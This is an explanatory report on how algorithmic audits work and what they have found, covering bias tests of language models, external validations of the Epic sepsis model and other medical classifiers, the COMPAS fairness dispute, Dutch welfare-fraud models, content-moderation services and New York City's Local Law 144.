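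Swapping names gets closer to measuring treatment. The auditor writes one request, changes only the name in it, and compares the answers, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with résumés. In 2013 Sweeney searched for 2,184 names on Google and, as Bandy recounts, found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people. With a language model, an auditor might ask what salary to offer Emily and what to offer Lakisha. A difference in the answers shows that the name matters, but it doesn't fully show why, because a name can suggest class and age as well as race.

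An audit that only swaps names to test for bias can miss other faults. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two models write nearly 10,000 reviews of scientific papers and varied who appeared to have written the papers. Author identity had minimal effect on the scores, but the models caught only a small fraction of the 145 errors that the researchers had planted in the papers. Telling the models in one sentence to verify the work roughly doubled the number they caught.

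All of these methods require a person to think of the prompts. Jones and colleagues (2023) automated that step. They chose a type of failure, such as a harmless-looking prompt followed by a toxic completion to which the model assigns high probability, and expressed it as a mathematical objective. Their program then changed one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, in the prompt or the completion, keeping changes that brought the text closer to the objective. On older models such as GPT-2, it found prompts that a person would be unlikely to think of. The method needs white-box access because it uses the model's internals to choose which tokens to try.

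### Who checks the toxicity scorer?

The RealToxicityPrompts scores come from Perspective, a classifier that makes errors of its own. Perspective is made by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Sap and colleagues audited a Jigsaw language tool, in a study Bandy lists among discrimination audits, and found that harmless posts in African American English were more likely than other harmless posts to get a high toxicity score.

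An invented example shows how this can spoil an audit. Suppose a chatbot writes something toxic in 1% of its answers, whichever dialect it uses. The scorer catches 90% of toxic answers, but it also flags 2% of harmless answers in standard English and 8% of harmless answers in African American English. The measured rates are then

- standard English: 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%
- African American English: 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.08 = 8.8%

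The chatbot looks three times as toxic in one dialect as in the other, although it behaves identically in both. Its developer could improve the overall score by training it to avoid the dialect scored as more toxic, which would make the product worse for the people the audit was meant to protect. Auditors can correct for the scorer's errors, as the lender's auditors did with their grader, but only if experts check samples from each dialect separately.

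### Why attention went where it did

The main reason is probably access. Anyone can query Google or a chatbot, but hardly anyone outside a hospital can run its sepsis alarm. Of the studies Urman and colleagues reviewed, 87 collected results from a platform without imitating a particular kind of user, and 48 did so while imitating one. Only one study examined a system's code, and it covered news apps whose source code was public.

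The right answers are also much easier to get for language models. The audit of the lender's classifier required loan officers to review 400 applications in full. An audit of the sepsis alarm requires confidential records and someone qualified to say which patients had sepsis. A researcher who wants to test a language model for toxicity can download 100,000 prompts and have another program score the responses, so a student with a modest budget can finish the work in weeks.

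A toxic answer is also easy to explain, because a newspaper can print a chatbot's insult and readers can see what is wrong with it without training. It's much harder to interest them in a model that is overconfident about women's loan applications. Academic incentives may add to this. Birhane and colleagues found that academic audits are usually done for publication and seldom come with demands for specific changes, which makes an available benchmark more attractive than a long negotiation for hospital data.

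The number of audits on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the subject involves, though this doesn't make the studies themselves bad.

### From words to actions

Developers now train chatbots to avoid slurs and to say neutral things about social groups, so the early tests find less bias. Researchers have responded by looking at what models do. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-5.4 to make everyday choices on behalf of *personas*, invented people with names, backgrounds and tastes.

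The situations came from an American government survey of how people spend their time, on activities from childcare to shopping. For each situation, the model played 20 personas from each group and chose between two reasonable actions. The groups differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. The study measured the gap between the group that chose an action most often and the group that chose it least. In one case, every persona from four political groups filled in the census online, but only 25% of the personas from the very conservative group did, a gap of 75 percentage points. In another, all 20 non-binary personas made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

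The atlas contains 506 cases with statistically significant gaps, from 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group. This doesn't mean that 63% of everyday decisions are biased, because when a situation showed no significant gap, the program could write a new one up to three times. With four attempts and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, chance alone could produce at least one false alarm in about 19% of combinations, or roughly 150. Chance therefore doesn't explain most of the cases. When Alexander and colleagues ran 306 of them on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups' choices came out in broadly the same order more than 92% of the time. But all three models used personas and situations that GPT-5.4 had written, and some of the stereotypes may come from that material.

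Next, 500 people compared pairs of cases and said which one more urgently needed review. When different people judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above chance. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, but another thought it fitted how women behave. People who believe a stereotype may not report it, which is a serious weakness in any audit that relies on the public to spot bias. Alexander and colleagues also told the model who each persona was, whereas an agent in real use would often have to guess and might act differently.

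Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, started from users' goals. They built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with its purpose, how it went and a satisfaction rating. In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 conversations, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet in 45 conversations (23.1%) the students' comments or ratings showed that they hadn't got what they wanted. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, while noting that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate.

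ChatGPT's most common failure was misunderstanding the request, which happened in 15 conversations. Seven conversations contained factual errors that the student noticed. None of the six categories of failure was toxicity or bias, which may be partly because a student who sees only her own answers can't tell whether someone with a different name would have got better ones. The students chose which conversations to submit, so 23.1% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students in general. Still, Ojewale and colleagues found problems that matter to users and that neither a toxicity score nor a name swap would detect.

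Other recent work has moved further from the earlier subjects. Many companies charge for language models by the token, and customers can't easily check the bill. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) sends prompts to a provider and keeps a running score of the evidence that it is misreporting its tokens. To limit false alarms to 5%, the method flags a provider only when the score reaches 20, the same threshold as for the sceptic who bet on the lender's decisions. So far the method has been tested on simulated providers. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) looks for signs that a developer trained a model on particular documents. Its test cases include copyrighted books and medical questions and answers.

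### Does the complaint hold for language models?

Researchers were auditing face classifiers, criminal-justice scores and the models that child-welfare agencies use well before ChatGPT appeared, so algorithm audits as a whole have not concentrated on generative models. Mökander and colleagues describe the auditing work before large language models as mostly about specific applications, such as recruitment, online search and medical diagnostics.

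For language models alone, the claim is plausible, but there seems to be no good count. *Navigating LLM Ethics* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) sorts papers from a review of 192 on the ethics of these models, placing 23 under bias and fairness, 7 under abusive language and 7 under auditing. Because auditing is a separate category, these figures can't show what share of audits concerned bias or toxicity. A collection of papers on ethics is also likely to contain a lot about bias.

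*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026), a more recent survey, suggests the opposite. It found that audits of language models mostly use standard benchmarks to measure abilities such as answering questions, and that bias is one of several narrower subjects, along with factual accuracy, privacy and reasoning. The survey gives no numbers, and it uses "audit" broadly enough to include many tests with no pass mark and no consequences. The literature is mainly about capability if those tests count as audits, but excluding them would probably leave bias and toxicity with a much larger share. To settle the question, researchers would have to define "audit" first, then search medical and legal journals as well as computing conferences, and record what kind of model each study tested.

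Products also separate classifiers from generative models less clearly than literature reviews do. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical mental health chatbot at a company. An employee types that she feels overwhelmed. The system looks up her recent messages about deadlines, and a separate classifier labels her as in crisis. The language model then writes a sympathetic reply, and the company files a formal report about her. An auditor who scored the reply for toxicity would miss the classifier's mistake.

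## What have audits of classifiers in specialised fields found?

Auditors of specialised classifiers have mostly found that a model does worse in use than in its developer's tests, sometimes much worse. Most of the evidence comes from external validations in medicine, with a few well-known cases each from courts, welfare offices and content moderation.

In specialised fields, only experts can supply the right answers, and two experts may disagree. In medicine, the condition a classifier is meant to detect is often rare, so auditors have to check many healthy patients to find a few ill ones. A model may also depend on practices at the hospital where it was trained, such as how soon staff order blood tests, and fail at a hospital with different practices.

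The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis does as much harm as 19 needless checks. If the alarm's scores are calibrated, it should ring whenever the risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. Overall accuracy ignores this difference in harm. An alarm that never rings is 93% accurate on a ward where 7% of patients have sepsis.

### A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

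The Epic Sepsis Model is a real counterpart to the invented sepsis alarm. Epic Systems, whose health-records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released it in 2018. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

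They compared the model's scores with records of who developed sepsis, for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their main measure was the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

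These counts follow from the published totals, at the alert threshold Michigan used:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 12% of the alerts were right, in large part because sepsis is rare. The alarm went off in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of those without, so an alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, but only from about 1 to 14 up to 1 to 7. Even if the alarm had caught every case at Michigan, with the same number of false alarms, only 29% of its alerts would have been right.

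Checking eight patients to find one with sepsis may be a good use of a nurse's time, so a figure of 12% isn't damning in itself. The bigger problem is that the alarm missed 67% of the stays with sepsis. When it did flag a case, doctors had often already acted. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons why Epic got better results. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded any score that came after a clinician had intervened.

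Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold was low. The first objection is reasonable, but the second is weaker because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

Results elsewhere varied a lot. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations, so in at least one the model did worse than chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window at two county emergency departments. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals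 with more sepsis and more cancer patients. A hospital therefore can't rely on either Michigan's figure or Epic's to predict how well the model will work there.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right this time. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

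To compare sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases. That took a threshold of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could catch a very different share of cases. Between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The 60% figure excludes some patients, because the model can't score people reliably in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that hour without a blood count. If those cases count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all cases there.

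As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues didn't try to measure whether either version saves lives.

### What counts as the right answer

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model in the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They hid the scores from everyone so that alerts couldn't influence treatment. They then evaluated the same scores, from 198,494 visits, against three standard definitions of sepsis.

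| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and training models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The AUC also depended on timing. Under Sepsis-3, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common early step when someone suspects sepsis. An honest auditor could report 0.94 or 0.75 for the same model, depending on the definition of sepsis and the cut-off time. The auditor needs to report both choices, and the hospital should make them before it sees any results.

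A precise definition can also be wrong for its purpose. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial model that picked out patients for extra help with complex health needs. The model predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients have had less access to care, so they tend to cost less than equally sick white patients. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

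The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its scores only with actual spending would have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they also had medical records and could count patients' illnesses. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses this case to illustrate *label bias*, which arises when developers train a model on a poor stand-in for what they want to predict.

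Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a much fairer version of the algorithm, and that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The study's figures therefore apply less widely than its lesson about labels.

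### Looking for the worst mistake

Most validations measure a model's average performance. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) want auditors to look for the worst mistake a model could make. In their procedure, adapted from engineering, auditors define what the model is for and what it should improve, map how it could fail, gather the data and documents, test it, and decide what to change.

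Auditors rank possible failures by scoring each one for severity and frequency. In the worked example, a model that detects hip fractures, both scales ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 could mean injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the combined score as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark on it. The score is only for deciding which risks to look at first. They also think auditors can get most of what they would learn from a model's code by sending it new cases through a web portal, so they are less worried about black-box access than Casper and colleagues are.

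Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) carried out the hip-fracture audit in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. The model was trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other X-rays from the same hospital, half of which showed fractures, it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. It did better than any of the doctors in the study.

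The team then tried the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.994 to 0.98, but sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%. This can happen because the AUC depends only on ranking. At Stanford, the model still scored nearly every fracture above nearly every healthy hip, but the fractures' scores were lower, and a quarter of them were below the threshold of 0.62. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to about 97%, with specificity at 88%. The Stanford sample had only 40 fractures, so the true sensitivity at the old threshold could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%, but even 87% would be a serious drop from 95.5%.

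A radiologist also reviewed every error on the Adelaide X-rays. The model got three of the six patients with abnormal bones wrong, for example from Paget's disease, compared with 2.5% of all cases. Three errors out of six is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this imprecision because they wanted to find possible dangers and leave measuring them for later. They also found that the model had missed one badly displaced fracture, which people would consider a simple case.

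Some of the people who built the model also audited it, and no hospital was using it yet, so strictly speaking this was a developer's evaluation. It still shows clearly how much a summary statistic can hide.

### A cancer registry borrows from drug trials

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) criticises research on auditing language models for dwelling on toxicity and bias. It examines a classifier at the cancer registry of British Columbia, in Canada. Older software flagged about 127,000 pathology reports a year as describing tumours that belong in the registry. Staff had to read them all, and about 38,000 had been flagged wrongly. The registry built a classifier to sort the reports using BERT, a small type of language model that here outputs a label instead of text.

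In testing, the model correctly classified 98% of the reportable tumours and 90% of the others. The registry then audited it in use by having experts classify a random sample of reports without knowing what the software had decided.

The statistical design is an *equivalence trial*, in which the starting assumption is that the model and the experts differ by at least 2 percentage points. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is within 2 points either way, which is the same kind of rule as the stricter one open to the lender's board.

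Gondara and colleagues calculate the sample size as

*N* = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.96) ÷ *δ*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *δ* is the margin and *p* the experts' expected accuracy. The two values of 1.96 come from their choice of a 5% significance level and 97.5% power. With *δ* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.98, *N* is 1,506. A margin of 4 points would need only 377 reports, and a margin of 1 point would need 6,024. The sample also depends heavily on how hard the task is. If experts were right only 85% of the time, the same 2-point margin would take nearly 9,800 reports, which is a real obstacle in fields where experts often disagree.

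The model clearly failed the audit, correctly classifying 85% of the reportable tumours, down from 98%, and 70% of the non-reportable ones, down from 90%. The team traced the failure to two decisions. They had filled the training data with unusual types of non-reportable tumour, so it no longer resembled the reports that arrive every day, and they had tuned the model's thresholds on that data. They then trained two simpler models on 40,000 randomly chosen reports and counted a tumour as reportable if either model flagged it. This system passed a repeat of the audit, and the registry began using it.

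This is one of the few published cases with every element of an audit, including a repair and a second check, although the registry audited its own system. The sample came only from reports that the older software had flagged, so the audit can't reveal cancers the older software missed.

The registry now audits a twelfth of the sample each month, or about 126 reports. If accuracy is 98%, experts should find two or three errors. A fall to 85% would produce about 19, which would be obvious. A fall to 96% would produce about five, but even at 98% accuracy, chance alone produces five or more in about one month in nine. The monthly checks can therefore catch a large drop in accuracy, but a slow decline takes most of the year to detect.

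### How often do hospitals check?

Many hospitals do much less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuous checks for declining performance. The radiology team described in *State of the AI* started putting algorithms into practice in 2019 but didn't begin monitoring them in earnest until 2024, even though its organisation has its own developers.

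Existing studies often lack a criterion for acceptable performance. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends setting a minimum performance for each group of patients in advance, and not using the system for any group where it performs below that minimum. None of the studies in that review had set such a minimum.

Automation may make checking harder. Radiology departments often find mistakes by comparing one radiologist's report with another's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this comparison disappears if software in Britain begins to report normal chest X-rays by itself, and suggests having radiologists re-read a random selection of them.

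### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges have seen its scores when deciding on bail and sentences. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
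|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, who were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated higher-risk. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that in the same data a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows.

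No tool could have satisfied both. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 400 out of 1,000 in another. A tool rates 60% of the reoffenders in each group as higher risk, which is 300 people in the first and 240 in the second. Suppose also that 60% of the people it rates as higher risk in each group reoffend. It must then give that rating to 500 people in the first group and 400 in the second, of whom 200 and 160 don't reoffend. In total, 500 people in the first group and 600 in the second don't reoffend, so the false alarm rate is 200 ÷ 500, or 40%, in the first group and 160 ÷ 600, or 27%, in the second.

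The general relationship, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017, is

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity

where *p* is the share who reoffend, or *base rate*, and PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms at all. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores. If a score of 7 means the same risk in both groups, the average scores of people who don't reoffend, and of those who do, can't both match across groups unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

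An auditor therefore has to choose which measure matters more, which is not a mathematical question. Someone held in jail because of a false alarm has good reason to object if such errors fall mostly on one group. A judge who sees a score of 7 needs it to mean the same risk in every group. Equal false alarm rates seem the better criterion when the tool leads to punishment, and calibration when it is used to decide who gets help, but reasonable people disagree.

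The base rates are also open to doubt. The data record arrests, so if police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, Black defendants will appear to reoffend more even if their behaviour is the same. In 2019 Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which inflated the base rates and positive predictive values but barely affected the false alarm rates.

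The argument over fairness drew attention away from accuracy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS's predictions were correct about 65% of the time, and a simple formula using only age and number of past convictions was about as accurate.

### Inside a welfare-fraud model

*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, examined a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used until 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. While ProPublica had only scores and outcomes, these journalists obtained the code, the trained model and data from its training. They could therefore vary one detail about an invented person at a time and see how the score changed.

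The model used 315 pieces of information, some of them caseworkers' opinions. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise someone's score. The training data came from people the city had already investigated, so it couldn't show how much fraud there was among everyone else. An outsider with black-box access might have found the differences between groups, but would have had trouble finding out that caseworkers' comments affected the score.

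Amsterdam tried to do better with a model called Smart Check, which used only 15 characteristics and excluded nationality and sex. The city gave unusual access to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. According to their 2025 investigation, an early version wrongly flagged more people who weren't Dutch, so the city reweighted the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications, it instead wrongly flagged more Dutch people and more women, and the city dropped the project. The case is good evidence that passing a fairness test on old data doesn't guarantee a fair result for new applicants.

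### Content moderation for hire

Large technology companies rent out classifiers that flag hateful posts, and many smaller websites use them. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested four of these services on text from existing collections of labelled examples. The table shows the services' errors on MegaSpeech, which has 50,000 examples, and on ToxiGen, which has many hateful statements that avoid obvious slurs.

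| Service | Harmless text flagged, MegaSpeech | Hate speech missed, MegaSpeech | Hate speech missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| Google | 41% | 12% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 42% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 37% | 56% |

Google's service flagged much more content of every kind, though Hartmann and colleagues couldn't entirely rule out a mistake in how they had used it. Their figures for ToxiGen show that missed hate speech was a larger problem than false positives, although they describe the problem as false positives. Amazon did so well on a third collection, Jigsaw, with false positive and false negative rates of about 8% each, that Hartmann and colleagues suspect it had trained its classifier on those examples.

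Half the examples in each collection were toxic. On a website where only 1% of posts are hateful, if the classifiers had the same error rates as on MegaSpeech, about 7% of the posts flagged by OpenAI's classifier would be hateful, and about 2% of those flagged by Google's. As with the sepsis alerts, most flags would be false alarms, but here each one may remove a post that someone had a right to publish.

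The researchers also swapped the group mentioned in otherwise identical sentences. Sentences mentioning most minorities got slightly higher toxicity scores than those mentioning the majority group, and the effect was strongest and most consistent for LGBTQ+ people. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 follow-up by Hartmann and a larger team, covered five services and five million queries. All five services missed coded hate speech. They also wrongly flagged posts that argued against hatred, and slurs that members of a group were using about themselves. A website that relied on such a service could block posts by some of the people it meant to protect.

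### When the classifier is a general language model

Platforms increasingly ask a general language model whether a post breaks their rules. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this practice, reports that different kinds of training push the errors in opposite directions. Models trained mainly to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, flagged too little abuse, while models also trained on human ratings of their answers, such as GPT-3.5, flagged too much. These models are old, so an auditor shouldn't assume that current ones err in the same direction.

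Biswas and colleagues found that a language model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic about 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. That doesn't establish an error, because the comments about Muslims may have been more abusive. In a simulation where auditors pooled their counts, two who fabricated theirs were enough to make the model look fair, even though the other 20 were honest. To guard against this, Biswas and colleagues propose giving less weight to auditors whose results are inconsistent from one round to the next, but they assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate with each other.

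Medical audits of general models often change a patient's social or demographic details while keeping the symptoms the same. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 emergency cases and nine models, collecting about 1.7 million answers. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

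In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave language models mortgage applications that differed only in race and credit score. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. When the researchers instructed the models to use no bias, the gap in approvals almost disappeared.

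That last result is encouraging for lenders, but it makes auditing harder. An auditor can record an ordinary classifier's version and threshold, but when the classifier is a language model, the prompt is part of it too, and one sentence in the prompt can change who gets a loan. A finding about one prompt may not hold for another, so auditors should record the exact wording, try several reasonable rewordings and report the range of results. The deployer should treat an edited prompt as a new version.

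The vendor can also change the underlying model. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. A hospital that had validated the March version would not have seen the change in its own records, because its prompt had stayed the same. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want banks to monitor deployed models for this kind of deterioration, but they focus on models that write text and mention classification only as another use for them.

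Checking an update can take little expert time. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and keeps 1,000 old messages for testing. It runs the old and new versions on these messages, and the versions disagree about 40. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so a doctor has to read only the 40 disagreements to learn how accuracy has changed. If the old version was right about 30 and the new one about 10, accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points. A split that uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the versions were equally accurate. This method doesn't measure overall accuracy, and the clinic needs the old version or a record of its answers.

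### Fields with few public audits

There are far fewer public audits in law, insurance and fraud detection than in medicine. In lending, most public audits are experiments on models that no lender is known to use. Banks check their models but rarely publish the results. Law firms must keep clients' documents confidential, and an insurer or tax office can argue that publishing a detailed audit would help people avoid detection.

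Audits are easier in medicine because universities run hospitals. Their researchers can access the records, understand them and build careers on publishing what they find, even when it embarrasses a supplier. Biswas and colleagues point out that in other fields, the cases an auditor needs are often held by different organisations that can't lawfully share them.

The correct answers an auditor needs may not exist either. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had sepsis, whether or not the alarm went off. But a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and an insurer that investigates only suspicious claims doesn't know how many of the others were false. To find out, they would have to approve some loans or investigate some claims at random, and few companies want to pay for that.

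## What have the first legally required audits shown?

Few companies publish an audit of a classifier unless a law requires it. Two laws already require published audits of systems in everyday use: New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms. New York's law has produced few public audits, and those are weak evidence about whether a tool discriminates. The European audits cover much more, but the public sees only an edited version of each report. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will add checks of high-risk systems, done mostly by the companies that build them.

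### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers *automated employment decision tools*, software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score or sort people who apply for a job or a promotion. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

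The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out the minimum content of an audit. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then turns those rates into impact ratios. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 ratios (2 + 7 + 14). The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

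The employer then posts a summary on its website. The summary gives the rates and ratios, the number of people in each category, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

An auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build, sell or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

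Local Law 144 requires employers to measure bias in their tools but sets no limit on it. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the calculation leaves out

The required calculation doesn't test whether the tool accurately predicts who will do the job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but with enough applicants its impact ratios would be close to 1.

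It also leaves out age and disability. A tool that scored video interviews could give low marks to everyone with a stammer and still have perfect ratios for sex and race.

Counting people above the median can also understate the gap between groups, because employers often interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool scores 550 of the men and 450 of the women above the median. The impact ratio is 45% ÷ 55%, or 0.82. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the top tenth of applicants will include about 122 men and 78 women. An employer that interviews only the top tenth then has a real ratio of about 0.64, but it can publish 0.82.

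### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. Some employers that shared a vendor had posted the same report, so there were only 13 different reports.

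Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything, so the 5% that did (18 employers) isn't a compliance rate. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 18 used a tool that the law covers, but 10% if 180 employers did.

The uncertainty comes from the law's definition, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, a bank needs an audit if it gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview, a written test and references 20% each, but not if it gives all four 25%. Applicants can't see these weights and have no formal way to challenge a bank's decision that it is exempt.

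Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt, *null compliance*. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may use no such tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may be keeping its audit secret, may have posted it where nobody can find it, or may have notified candidates by post or email. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York.

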